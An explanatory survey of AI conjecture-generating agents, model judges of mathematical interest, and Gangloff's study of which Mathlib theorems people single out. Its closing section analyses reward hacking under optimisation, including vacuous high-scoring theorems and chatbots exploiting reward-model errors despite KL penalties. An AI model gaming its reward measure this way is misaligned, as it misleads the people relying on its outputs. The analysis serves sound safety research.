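Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026), in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, asked both language models and a mathematician to compare conjectures. Their agent, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, starts from one paper and follows its citations backwards and forwards. It records the setting, assumptions and conclusion of each relevant theorem. When one theorem builds on another, it also records what changed and what new idea the change required. It uses the resulting graph to look for a next step, drops candidates it finds in the literature and submits one conjecture. A second agent with the same model, tools and budget can choose its own method.

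One of the starting papers concerns Wythoff Nim, a game in which two players take tokens from two piles. A player may take any number from one pile or the same number from both, and whoever takes the last token wins. The positions in which the player to move loses against perfect play follow a pattern based on the golden ratio. The paper proves that if someone relabels finitely many positions as wins or losses, the pattern eventually returns, shifted by whole numbers.

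Both agents tried to extend this theorem to a family of related games and found that whole-number shifts did not work there. The unconstrained agent went back to the original game and proposed a refinement. The agent with the graph kept looking and found a 2009 paper, two citations away, in which a few special relabellings of the related games produce fractional shifts. It then conjectured a formula for the shifts that covers every finite relabelling of every game in the family, with the two earlier theorems as special cases. The language-model judges preferred this conjecture.

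Three models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5) judged the pairs of conjectures from 30 papers. Each model saw each pair in both orders, and a choice that changed with the order counted as a tie. The agent with the graph won 50 of the 90 comparisons, the other agent won 29, and 11 were ties, so the agent with the graph won 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties. This is statistically significant if the comparisons are treated as independent, but they aren't, because all three models judged the same pairs. Counting each paper once gives the same 63%, with a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 79%, which includes 50%, or no preference.

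A collaborating mathematician compared the pairs from 12 of the papers without knowing which agent had produced which conjecture. The mathematician, an author of all 12 papers, preferred the agent with the graph on eight of them. Tossing a coin would give a split at least that uneven 39% of the time. The mathematician also agreed with the majority of the models on nine of the 12 pairs. Like the models, the mathematician favored the agent with the graph overall, but 12 comparisons are too few to confirm the result.

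The models rated the graph agent's conjectures as more significant, ambitious and insightful, but less plausible, favouring that agent on plausibility in only 32% of the judgements that were not ties. Some such trade-off is probably unavoidable. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) places discoveries on a narrow frontier, where the training data make a claim more likely than noise without settling whether it is true. False guesses come from the same frontier, and the paper derives a bound on the ratio of discoveries to false guesses.

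### What a judge's instructions settle

A referee model examines each conjecture individually before the comparisons. It is instructed to judge whether a strong researcher in the area should spend substantial time on the conjecture, and to give evidence for each favourable verdict.

| Criterion | Favourable verdict | What the referee must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Clear | A precise restatement |
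| Correctness | Plausible | Checks of special cases, small computations or known theorems |
| Novelty | New | The closest earlier results, and how the conjecture goes beyond each |
| Difficulty | Not easy | An attempt to settle it, and where the attempt gets stuck |
| Significance | Significant | What people would learn that they do not already understand |

The referee must raise a blocking objection if it considers the conjecture false, already known or routine. A model from a different company checks every serious objection, and the conjecture fails if any blocking objection survives this check.

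The referee also scores clear conjectures from 1 to 3 on several scales. For ambition, 1 means a routine exercise, 2 a substantial project and 3 a major open problem. For new mechanisms, 1 means that existing techniques clearly suffice, 2 that they would need real adaptation and 3 that the problem needs fundamentally new ideas. For interest, 1 means "few would care" and 2 means that some experts would. Another scale rates how much settling the conjecture would advance understanding of the area.

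This wording gives the referee more specific rules than a request to rate importance would. The referee cannot call a conjecture new without searching the literature, or hard without trying to prove it. The referee also cannot dismiss a conjecture as routine only because it weakens an assumption or changes the setting.

But judging value still depends mostly on the model's own taste. For example, the claim that a particular remote digit of π is 7 is clear and new, and an attempt to settle it would soon get stuck. Only the significance criterion would reliably exclude it, unless a very literal referee counted learning the digit as significant. The interest scale doesn't define "few" people, so a good conjecture could score 1 just because its field is small. The top score for ambition is also hard to apply to a new conjecture, because conjectures usually become major open problems only after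 many people have tried and failed to settle them.

In the final comparison, judges choose the conjecture that would contribute more to the research community if somebody pursued it. They are given six considerations, from significance to insight, but no weights, so each judge decides how much plausibility to give up for ambition. The number theorist Bryan Birch has proposed a more concrete standard. As *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) describes it, a significant machine-assisted discovery should, among other things, be important enough to spark new research. Whether a discovery has sparked new research is easier to verify, but only years later.

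### How well models judge research

A judge with clear instructions must still be able to recognise good work. Gangloff found that a model's ratings predict which theorems mathematicians single out, but those theorems already have proofs, and a new conjecture gives a judge less information. A judge also has to read the literature correctly. Zeng and colleagues found that PatternMiner's agent sometimes took a theorem from a paper without noticing all of its conditions, which can appear far from the theorem. A judge that made the same mistake could wrongly reject a new conjecture as already known.

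Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that model judges may favour particular writing styles, or conjectures that sound ambitious. A bias towards ambitious-sounding conjectures could explain part of the graph agent's lead. A model might also rate its own output above better work by people. This probably didn't distort their comparison, since the same model wrote both conjectures in each pair, but it would matter more in a system that chose between its own conjectures and those of mathematicians. Using a judge from another company might help, unless that judge also favours the way models write.

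### PatternMiner: starting from problems people value

PatternMiner depends less on a model's opinion, because Zeng and colleagues started it on five problems from a well-known survey by the combinatorialist Richard Stanley. They chose these problems partly because mathematicians in the field already consider them important. The agent still has to find narrower questions within each problem. For each conjecture, it searches for the closest known results, checks whether they already imply it, and assesses whether settling it would clarify or rule out work in an active area.

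PatternMiner proved new theorems related to four of the five problems. On the fifth, it mainly rediscovered known theorems and found an unexplained numerical pattern. One of its theorems settles two conjectures that other mathematicians had published in 2026. This is better evidence of value than a model's rating, because people had asked for the result before PatternMiner found it.

A theorem's value can change quickly. PatternMiner also proved restrictions on any counterexample to the Kazhdan–Lusztig combinatorial invariance conjecture in the smallest open case. OpenAI then settled the whole conjecture, which made the restrictions largely unnecessary. A judge could have correctly rated them highly a few months earlier.

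Zeng and colleagues also gave GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol one 15-minute attempt at each problem without PatternMiner's workflow. These attempts often produced formulas for special cases, while PatternMiner tended to find more general statements. The researchers suggest that constant feedback from examples may give a model better research taste, but they acknowledge that PatternMiner had far more computing time. People also redirected one of PatternMiner's searches.

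### Can language models make the leap to new premises?

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models cannot reach new premises by abduction, which scientific invention requires. He uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds. Deduction applies a rule to a case to get a result. Induction infers a rule from many cases and their results. Abduction starts from a surprising result and proposes a case, or a new rule, that would explain it. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction.

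Zahavy's main example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Newton's theory of gravity fitted nearly all the data, and astronomers blamed the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet, so there was almost no error for induction to correct. Einstein could not have deduced his premises either, because deduction needs premises to start from. Zahavy thinks he reached them through a thought experiment, in which he imagined that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He thinks a current model could plausibly derive the theory if somebody supplied Einstein's assumptions, but could not have come up with them. He proposes giving AI systems a simulated physical world in which they can run such experiments.

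The implications for mathematics are less clear. Zahavy designed his remedy for the physical sciences, and suggests that in mathematics the simulation would take place in "the abstract landscape of formal systems". If computing examples counts as simulation, PatternMiner and the agent that studied Wythoff Nim already do something like it. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) accepts his question but argues that none of Peirce's three kinds of reasoning can explain new mathematical content by itself. It proposes four routes to such content.

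The Wythoff conjecture fits the definition of abduction because whole-number shifts unexpectedly failed, and the agent proposed a new rule that explained both the old theorem and the exceptions. So the claim that language models cannot do abduction at all looks too strong.

The best outputs of these systems fit a narrower claim, that the systems have not yet produced premises or concepts that reorganise a subject. The Wythoff conjecture unifies two theorems using ideas that both already contained. The Neural Jacobian Conjecture applies an old question to a standard kind of network, and PatternMiner's theorems answer questions about quantities that mathematicians had long studied. None of them introduces a concept as far-reaching as that of a group.

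However, these systems had little opportunity to do so. MECA's agents may not change the central object of a problem or add assumptions from outside a fixed list. The graph of theorems directs its agent towards extensions of known results, and Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss connections between distant areas. We therefore can't tell from the outputs whether language models are incapable of the leap, as Zahavy believes, or whether the systems' developers have mostly asked for something else.

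Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, tested more directly whether small language models could discover zero for themselves. The models failed without examples of zero but improved substantially after training on tens or hundreds of them. Earlier training on ordinary language roughly halved the number of examples they needed. These models were about the size of GPT-2, from 2019, so their failure is weak evidence about current models. Testing a current model this way would require removing a concept such as groups, and everything that depends on it, from the training data, which is hardly practical for such a common concept.

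## Testing a measure against mathematicians' choices

A compression formula, an evolved program and a language model will usually rank the same list of theorems differently. One way to choose between them is to check each ranking against choices mathematicians have already made, which economists call revealed preferences. Gangloff studied these preferences on a large scale, mostly in Mathlib, and reported in November 2026 that a simple statistical model predicts them about as well as a language-model judge does. Smaller studies have collected stated preferences by asking people directly what they value.

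### Three records of what people single out

Mathlib's contributors leave traces of which results they consider important. Gangloff took 237,115 theorems, leaving out those that Lean generates automatically, and gave them three labels:

- Marked: the documentation at the top of a file lists the theorem among the file's main results (3,205 theorems).
- Listed: the theorem appears on one of four lists kept alongside Mathlib, such as a well-known list of 100 theorems for comparing proof checkers, or the topics of an undergraduate curriculum (414 theorems).
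- Named: a comment beside the theorem calls it by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem (1,684 theorems).

The labels barely overlap. Of the theorems that have at least one of any two labels, only 3% to 10% have both.

The study assumes that the more interesting a group finds a theorem, the more likely the group is to single it out. If so, the labels contain information about how the group would rank theorems, even though each label is only yes or no.

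### From features to a ranking

Gangloff describes each theorem by 15 features that a program can compute as soon as somebody has proved it. Some concern the statement, such as its length, its number of hypotheses, how low a probability a language model assigns to its wording, and how much it differs from earlier results. Others concern the proof, such as its length relative to the statement, the longest chain of earlier results it depends on, and how evenly the results it uses are spread across subfields.

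Proofs are longer in some subfields than in others, so the model replaces each measurement with the theorem's percentile within its own subfield. It then uses logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

probability of being singled out = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₅x₁₅.

The x's are the percentiles, the w's are the weights, and b reflects how rarely the group singles out anything. Suppose a model has only two features, with b = −6 and weights of 2 for chain length and 1 for the proof-to-statement ratio. A theorem at the 90th percentile for chain length and the 70th for the ratio has s = −6 + 1.8 + 0.7 = −3.5, which gives a probability of 2.9%. A theorem at the 40th and 80th percentiles has s = −4.4 and a probability of 1.2%. Both probabilities are low because few theorems have a label, but only their order matters.

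Fitting means finding the weights that best separate the labelled theorems from the rest. Gangloff divided Mathlib's files into five groups, fitted the weights on four groups and tested them on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been used once for testing.

The test score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen labelled theorem scores higher than a randomly chosen unlabelled one. For example, suppose two labelled theorems score 9 and 5, and three unlabelled ones score 7, 4 and 2. The labelled theorem scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 5 against 7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Gangloff compared only theorems from the same subfield and averaged the results.

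### What predicted the labels

| Predictor | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later use | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Proof-to-statement ratio | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Judge shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All features known at proof time | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Features and judge combined | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

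The proof-to-statement ratio is clearly somewhat informative, but the chain of earlier results alone does better, and the full set of features does better still. This is good evidence against relying on any single proxy.

Main results are rare, so an AUROC of 0.783 is less useful in practice than it sounds. About 14 in a typical 1,000 theorems are marked as main results. At this AUROC, a marked theorem ranks below more than 200 of the unmarked ones on average, so a system that kept only its top 14 would probably miss most of the main results.

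The judge was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. It rated how significant working mathematicians would consider each result, from 0 for a routine lemma to 9 for a famous landmark, without seeing the theorem's name. The comparison in the table slightly favors the features, which include facts about the proof that the judge did not see. On about 24,000 theorems where the judge saw the proof too, it scored 0.761 on marked theorems against 0.748 for the features, effectively a tie. On listed theorems it led by 0.820 to 0.775. Gangloff's explanation is that the judge has learned the canon, the results that people teach and survey, which no feature of a proof records. A current model might widen that lead. But adding the features to the judge's ratings improved predictions for all three labels, so a system would do well to use both.

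Gangloff measured a theorem's later use in several ways, including the number of results that use it, a version of PageRank and compression gain. Adding all of these measures to the features known at proof time changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. This is convenient for a discovery system, which has to judge a theorem before anyone has used it. Heavily used lemmas may still be valuable, since the result shows only that people rarely single them out for being used.

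The words contributors choose show a similar gap between use and importance. Lean treats "theorem" and "lemma" identically, but people usually reserve "theorem" for major results. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) matched about 176,000 Mathlib results to the word used for each in the source code. A "theorem" has an average of 5.16 citations from other results and a "lemma" has 3.52, so the choice of word tracks use. However, 37% of the theorems have no citations from other results, compared with 39% of the lemmas. One of the most cited results, that two functions are equal if they always give equal outputs, is a "lemma" with 15,574 citations.

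Gangloff's weights can also be read as a description of taste, although only their signs are reliable because some features overlap. They favour theorems with a proof that is long relative to the statement, a long chain of earlier results, and sources in several subfields. They also favour explicitly stated hypotheses and novelty relative to earlier results. But they count against statements whose wording is improbable according to a general language model, whereas Colton and colleagues listed surprisingness among the reasons for interest, and *Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts Towards an AI Mathematician* expects useful theorems to be surprising. These findings may not conflict, because a language model can assign high probability to a famous theorem's wording even if the theorem surprised mathematicians when it was new.

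### How much of the taste is shared

To find out whether the three groups value the same things, Gangloff fitted one set of shared weights plus a correction for each group. On marked theorems, the shared weights alone reach an AUROC of 0.758, and the correction raises it to 0.783. Since chance is 0.5, the shared weights keep

(0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) = 0.258 / 0.283 = 91%

of the signal. The same calculation gives 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named ones.

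These percentages somewhat overstate how well the shared weights work, because each group's own choices helped set those weights. A stricter test is to fit the weights on one label and use them to predict another. Weights fitted on listed theorems reach 0.737 on marked ones, and weights fitted on named theorems reach 0.706. By the same formula, they keep 84% and 73% of the signal. So the groups have a lot in common, but a system trained to recognise famous theorems would be noticeably worse at finding the main results of an ordinary file.

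When Gangloff gave each subfield its own weights, the AUROC for marked theorems fell by 0.019, even though Gowers's account of two cultures suggests that algebraists and probabilists also differ in taste. A subfield has fewer theorems to learn from than the whole library, so its weights are noisier, and any real difference in taste was too small to make up for the noise. The result was the same for about 30 subject categories of research papers. These tests can detect only differences in taste that the features can express. For example, none of the 15 features measures how widely people can reuse a method, which Gowers considered central to combinatorics.

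Individual authors did show tastes of their own. Gangloff took the 500 most prolific authors in a sample of papers from arXiv, the main site where mathematicians post new work, and looked at which results they chose to state in their introductions. The study split each author's papers into two halves and estimated from each half how far the author's weights departed from everyone's. The correlation between the two halves was 0.15 to 0.27, depending on a model setting, compared with 0.01 for halves from two different authors and 0.04 to 0.05 for two random sets of papers from the author's main category.

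Subfields and authors contrast partly because Gangloff tested them differently. Gangloff checked whether separate weights for each subfield improved predictions, but for authors checked whether their departures were consistent. An author's own correction improved predictions for that author's other papers by only 0.008. Individual taste therefore has a real but small effect, and the tastes of people in the same field probably average out.

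### Other libraries, papers and later choices

All three groups belong to the culture around Mathlib, so their agreement could reflect a common education. Gangloff therefore applied the shared weights to two formal libraries with different communities and logics, Metamath's main library and HOL Light. Only five features exist in all three libraries. The last column of the table shows how well these five features perform when fitted to each library's own label.

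| Library and label | Theorems singled out | Mathlib's weights | Own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath, list of 100 theorems | 74 | 0.769 | 0.778 |
| Metamath, named after a person | 138 | 0.672 | 0.654 |
| Metamath, cited from a textbook | 2,285 | 0.547 | 0.580 |
| Metamath, other names | 1,317 | 0.416 | 0.583 |
| HOL Light, list of 100 theorems | 27 | 0.686 | 0.739 |
| HOL Light, named after a person | 55 | 0.749 | 0.715 |
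| HOL Light, other names | 90 | 0.536 | 0.741 |

Mathlib's weights work well for landmark theorems and for results named after a person. On results named after a person, they do better than the library's own weights, probably because so few examples were available for fitting the library's own. They fail on results with other names, and in Metamath they do worse than chance. Most of these results are elementary laws, such as the commutative law, which have short proofs near the bottom of the library and matter because so much else depends on them. A discovery system using these weights would tend to undervalue the elementary laws it found.

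Mathematicians' choices were harder to predict in research papers. Using 20,144 arXiv papers from 2010 to 2018, Gangloff tried to predict which of a paper's results its authors had stated in the introduction. Informal proofs leave most of their dependencies implicit, so several features were missing, and the study fitted new weights instead of reusing those from Mathlib. Features of the statement alone reached only 0.529, features of the proof 0.626 and the judge 0.669. The chain of earlier results within the paper reached 0.620 by itself, so the preference for results that build on many others seems to extend beyond formal libraries.

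The study also tested whether its methods could predict people's later choices. Models trained on Mathlib's lists as they stood at four dates between January 2024 and July 2025 predicted which theorems curators would add later with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.85. The judge did better, at 0.85 to 0.89, but most of the additions were classics that it could already have encountered, such as Roth's theorem. Predicting which results later papers would cite by number was a better test for research, and the scores were much lower, at 0.569 for the features, 0.591 for the judge and 0.601 for the two combined. Predictions based on whether a result was in the introduction and whether it was labelled a theorem or a lemma scored 0.625.

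The judge and the features both did slightly better on 1,418 papers posted after the language models' release than on the older papers, so memory of the papers does not explain the judge's success.

### Definitions

The method works poorly for definitions. Mathlib's files also list 2,735 of the 43,306 definitions as main ones. Features known when somebody writes a definition predict whether it is listed with an AUROC of 0.609, and the judge reaches 0.549. Weights fitted on theorems reach 0.522, which is close to guessing. Later use is the best of these predictors, at 0.677, although it was the worst for theorems.

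Part of this may come from how people write files. A file's theorems are usually about its main definition, and those theorems then count as uses of it. Gangloff also tested whether a definition's form predicts its later use, by trying to predict which of 7,577 definitions that existed in July 2024 would be in the most-used tenth about two years later. Form did not improve the predictions once the model accounted for how much people were already using each definition.

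This fits the history of the Legendre symbol, but it is a problem for discovery systems, which have to choose definitions before they have any theorems about them.

### Close variants of a theorem

A system that explores also produces many versions of the same idea and has to decide which to keep. For example, a prover could establish all four of the following statements about primes, but a textbook needs only one. Euclid's theorem is that for every n, there is a prime larger than n. A special case is that there is a prime larger than 1,000. A weaker version is that for every n, there is a prime at least as large as n, and a more general one is that for all n and k, there are at least k primes larger than n.

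Gangloff had a language model write variants like these, along with trivial ones, for results that people had singled out, and kept the variants that an AI prover could prove in Lean. This left 1,467 groups, typically with six candidates each. Without the trivial variants, a model fitted to this task picked the real theorem in 62% of groups, compared with 45% for the judge and 26% expected from random choice.

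The success depended on hindsight. One feature uses a language model to measure how surprising a statement is, given the preceding part of the file. Whoever wrote the file had already chosen the theorem, and the text leads up to it, so the real version is less surprising than its variants. A discovery system has no such text for a new result. With trivial variants included, the model picked the real theorem in 55% of groups using all its features, but in only 33% without the features that use the file. Random choice would pick it in 21%.

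Even the remaining 12 points reflected patterns in how the model wrote the variants, not a real preference. Gangloff fitted the weights on every type of variant except one and tested them on the missing type, this time also leaving out the counts of arguments, which reveal how a variant was made. The weights scored the real theorem above a weaker version 55% of the time and above a more general one 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They scored it above a special case only 16% of the time.

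Telling main results from ordinary lemmas is easier, but it is still hard when the lemma comes from the same file and usually has a statement of similar size. In these pairs, the full set of features, with each statement scored after its own preceding text, ranked the main result higher about 60% of the time, and the judge chose it 65% of the time. So a good part of the 0.783 on marked theorems probably comes from telling big theorems from small ones.

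### Fame, teaching and convention

The labels are imperfect evidence of interest. Gangloff points out that a well-known author's result is more likely to get a name than an equally interesting one by an obscure author, and that a curriculum may include a theorem because it is easy to prove in class. Mathematicians may cite a technical lemma because they need it, even if they don't find it interesting. An interesting result in a paper that few people read may never get a label.

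Gangloff argues that these distortions affect different labels. Fame influences names and teaching influences curricula, but neither determines what a contributor marks as the main result of a file. A preference that appears in all three labels is therefore unlikely to come from one distortion. This argument is reasonable, but contributors choose the main results of their own files, so the best theorem in a minor file gets the label, while an impressive supporting result in a major file may not.

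A more serious problem for discovery systems is that people also chose the unlabelled theorems, since contributors and reviewers thought each one worth adding to Mathlib. The study therefore measures how well the features separate main results from useful supporting ones, while a discovery system has to separate useful results from pointless ones. Mathlib contains few pointless results, such as remote digits of π, so the model had little chance to learn to reject them. The features failed on machine-written variants, which are the closest the study comes to the candidates a discovery system would face.

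### Asking people directly

In a survey, researchers can include material that nobody has selected and ask people for their reasons. For *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) recruited 63 people with some college mathematics through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person rated 10 of the study's 18 problems for interest and difficulty on scales from 0 to 100, thinking about each problem for at least a minute before rating it. Participants could interpret "interesting" however they wished. The 18 problems were eight from American school competitions, a modified version of each, and two controls, including "What is 28 + 13?"

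Twelve language models rated the same problems. The researchers compared each model's average ratings with people's using R², the proportion of the variation in one set of averages that a straight-line fit to the other explains. R² ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78 across the models. When the researchers split the people into two random halves, the halves agreed with an R² of 0.72 on average, so the best models predicted people's average ratings about as well as another group of people did. However, the sample had only eighteen problems, and it included some as simple as 28 + 13, which makes agreement easier.

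A model can match people's average rating without matching the spread of their ratings. If one person rates a problem 20 and another rates it 80, a model that always answers 50 matches their average but is 30 points away from each of them. The researchers measured this difference with the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points by which ratings must move to turn one set into the other. Two halves of the human sample were 9.5 points apart. The models were between 12.4 and 21.9 points away from the people, and the closest was Mistral 7B, a small and fairly weak model. Pooling the answers of four models reduced the distance to 9.1. A discovery system that used a single model as its judge would therefore probably miss problems that a minority of people love.

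The models' ratings of interest also closely tracked their ratings of difficulty. The R² between the two averaged 0.47 for individual people and was around 0.9 for the reasoning models. Some of this gap may be noise, since each person rated only 10 problems. But if model judges do treat hard problems as interesting, adding one to a system that already rewards difficulty would correct less than its designers hope.

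The models' ratings matched people's less closely when the problems were machine-written. Three of the models wrote 90 competition problems, and the researchers removed 12 that were faulty. Another 30 people rated 24 of the rest without knowing that a machine had written them, and their ratings averaged about 60 whichever model had written the problems. People therefore found the problems reasonably interesting, but even the best model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with theirs, which was not statistically significant. As with Gangloff's variants, a measure that worked on human mathematics was much less reliable on a machine's output.

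Mishra and colleagues also surveyed 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, who rated how important each of 11 possible reasons for interest in a problem was to them. The competitors' answers for each reason ranged from "not important" to "very important", while most models gave only one or two different answers per reason, even when asked 50 times. The three reasons competitors gave most often for finding particular problems interesting were a simple and elegant statement, a solution that needs no sophisticated techniques, and an elegant solution.

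Pedro Quaresma and Pierluigi Graziani surveyed experts about theorems in geometry. *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry* (2024), which sets out the plan for the survey, proposed starting with a network of 49 experts from 19 countries. Open-ended questions asked the experts to recall a time they had called a theorem interesting in a class or lecture, explain why, name theorems they find interesting, and give at least five adjectives for them. According to Gangloff, Quaresma and Graziani's 2026 analysis found six dimensions of interest: simplicity and clarity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, aesthetic value, and historical or pedagogical relevance.

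In *Interesting and Important Mathematics*, Tanswell and Inglis (2025) examined 4,423 unprompted uses of "interesting" and 6,501 of "important" in 5,087 arXiv papers. They found that mathematicians apply these words to many kinds of things besides definitions, theorems and proofs, so labels on theorems and definitions cover only part of what mathematicians say they value.

### Where choices and answers agree

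Mathematicians' choices and their answers agree best on depth. The geometry experts named conceptual depth in their answers, and in Mathlib, Metamath and HOL Light people tend to single out theorems that rest on long chains of earlier results. A longer chain suggests greater depth in Hardy's sense, though it is a crude measure. Both kinds of evidence also suggest that people share much of their taste but differ individually.

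The Olympiad competitors and the geometry experts both praised simple statements, but listed and named theorems in Mathlib tend to have longer statements than other theorems. This is probably because most of Mathlib consists of tiny lemmas, and nearly any substantial theorem looks long next to them. The preference for proofs that are long relative to their statements is closer to what people describe.

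The findings on usefulness are harder to reconcile. The geometry experts named it as a source of interest, but later use did not help to predict which theorems people single out. The experts may have meant useful to students or engineers, which a dependency graph does not record. Or people may sincerely value usefulness and still leave useful lemmas off lists.

Gangloff counts a theorem's place in a curriculum as a distortion when the theorem was included because it is easy to teach, but Quaresma and Graziani's experts said that pedagogical relevance helps make a theorem interesting. A question about classes and lectures may have encouraged that answer. Still, a designer who tries to remove the influence of teaching from the labels might remove something that mathematicians say they value.

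## Finding where a measure fails under optimisation

Gangloff tested measures on theorems that people had already written. A discovery system searches for whatever scores highest, and it can reach statements that no mathematician would bother to write down. A good AUROC on Mathlib is therefore weak evidence about the statements that score highest in such a search.

Developers of chatbots have a similar problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The value specification problem is the same if mathematicians' choices replace these preferences and a conjecturer replaces the chatbot, and much of the theory carries over.

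### A theorem about numbers that do not exist

A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. Every known perfect number is even. As of July 2026, nobody knew whether an odd one exists, though Ochem and Zelinsky (2026) studied what form some of them would have to take in *On odd perfect numbers with exactly one even exponent greater than 2*. Any odd perfect number must be greater than 10¹⁵⁰⁰, as Ochem and Rao (2012) proved in *Odd perfect numbers are greater than 10¹⁵⁰⁰*, improving on the bound of 10³⁰⁰ that Richard Brent, Graeme Cohen and Herman te Riele reached in 1991.

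Now consider this statement:

*Every odd perfect number below 10¹⁵⁰⁰ is a palindrome.*

Every odd perfect number below 10¹⁵⁰⁰ is a palindrome, a number that reads the same backwards, like 12321. This statement is true because there are no odd perfect numbers in that range, so none can be an exception. For the same reason, every odd perfect number below 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ends in 3, and none of them is a palindrome. A proof checker would accept all three theorems.

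The only known way to prove them is to prove the bound, which takes a huge case analysis. Suppose 9 is the highest power of 3 that divides an odd perfect number N. The divisors of 9 add up to 13, so 13 must also divide N. The proof then considers each possible power of 13, which brings in more primes, and a computer follows every branch until it reaches a contradiction or shows that N exceeds the bound. The 1991 proof already had 12,655 such endpoints.

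Several measures would give the palindrome theorem a high score. Its statement fits on one line and its proof is very long, so its proof-to-statement ratio is high. HR's surprisingness score would also be high, because "perfect" is defined using divisors and "palindrome" using decimal digits, and the two definitions share few earlier concepts. A search of the literature would probably find nothing like it. Gangloff's weights also give higher scores to long proofs, long chains of earlier results and novelty.

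HR's applicability measure would score the statement low because it covers no examples. A small change of wording avoids the low score. "Every perfect number below 10¹⁵⁰⁰ is even or a palindrome" makes the same claim but covers 17 examples, from 6 to a number with 1,373 digits.

Storing the bound in the library would also help, because the palindrome theorem would then have a one-line proof and its ratio would fall sharply. However, a system rewarded for the ratio gets more total reward if it never stores the bound, since it can then score highly on palindromes, then on numbers ending in 3, and so on.

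A better test is to replace the conclusion with its opposite and see whether the prover still succeeds. This would not reject worthwhile theorems about objects that may not exist. Ochem and Zelinsky proved that if exactly one of the even exponents in an odd perfect number's prime factorisation is greater than 2, then 3 raised to the power 23 billion divides the number. That theorem may also be vacuous, but a proof of the opposite conclusion would show that no such number exists, which would be a real discovery. The test does not filter out a theorem about a remote digit of π, because the opposite claim is false.

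### How much value survives selection

Even a measure with no such gaps overstates the value of whatever it ranks first. Suppose that

score = value + error,

where value and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, so the best of 100 candidates has an expected score of 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Value and error vary equally, so each contributes half of this on average, and the expected value is only 1.77.

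| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected value | Expected value of the truly best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

However long the search, the winner's expected value is half its score, but a longer search still finds better theorems on average. With a less accurate measure, the same search finds less valuable theorems. If the error's standard deviation is 3, the highest-scoring of 100 theorems has an expected score of 7.93 and an expected value of 0.79.

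### When large errors are common

These results depend on large errors being extremely rare. A candidate could score 10 with a value and error of 5 each, or with a value of 0 and an error of 10. If value and error both follow bell curves, the first combination is about 70 billion times as likely, so a high score is good evidence of high value.

Now suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1. It exceeds 10 for one candidate in 100, while the value exceeds 5 for only about one in 3.5 million. Nearly every score above 10 therefore belongs to an ordinary theorem with a large error.

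Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this in general. They write V for the value and X for an independent error, and they consider the average value of candidates that score at least t. If the error is heavy-tailed, roughly meaning that a large total usually comes from one extreme draw, and large values are sufficiently rarer than large errors, then

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

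Choosing only the highest scorers then ends up no better than choosing at random. If the error is light-tailed enough, as in a bell curve, and value has no upper limit, the average value of the highest scorers grows without limit.

More searching can make the results worse, as a made-up example shows. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is a vacuous theorem with a score of 20 and a value of 0, and the rest follow the bell curves above. Among 100 candidates, there is a 90% chance of no vacuous theorem, so the winner's expected value is about 1.6. Among 10,000, there is almost certainly at least one vacuous theorem, which wins, so the expected value drops to practically 0. If vacuous theorems are worth less than the average candidate, the search does worse than a random choice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call it weak Goodhart when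 optimising the measure is useless and strong Goodhart when it is harmful, and prove that the tail of the error determines which occurs.

Measures of mathematical value look vulnerable to optimisation, since a system can raise the ratio of proof length to statement length without limit by choosing more distant digits of π. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the worst outcome in training. A bound helps less when a system keeps only its top results, because a cap only ties the worst theorems with good ones. Taking the logarithm of the score instead would leave the ranking unchanged.

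Chatbot developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour, measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty is not guaranteed to work either when the errors are heavy-tailed. A model can behave almost as before but occasionally produce something with an extremely high score, which can make its average reward arbitrarily high with almost no penalty. A conjecturer could do the same by occasionally producing a palindrome theorem.

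Experiments on reward models confirm the basic problem but are more encouraging about the tails. Kwa and colleagues cite work by Leo Gao and colleagues, who used a large reward model as a stand-in for people's real preferences and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As a chatbot optimised a smaller model's score, the large model's score rose and then fell. Kwa and colleagues looked for extreme errors in two openly available reward models. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, and most of the rewards roughly followed a bell curve. A targeted search for high-scoring gibberish found none with a reward large enough to outweigh the penalty.

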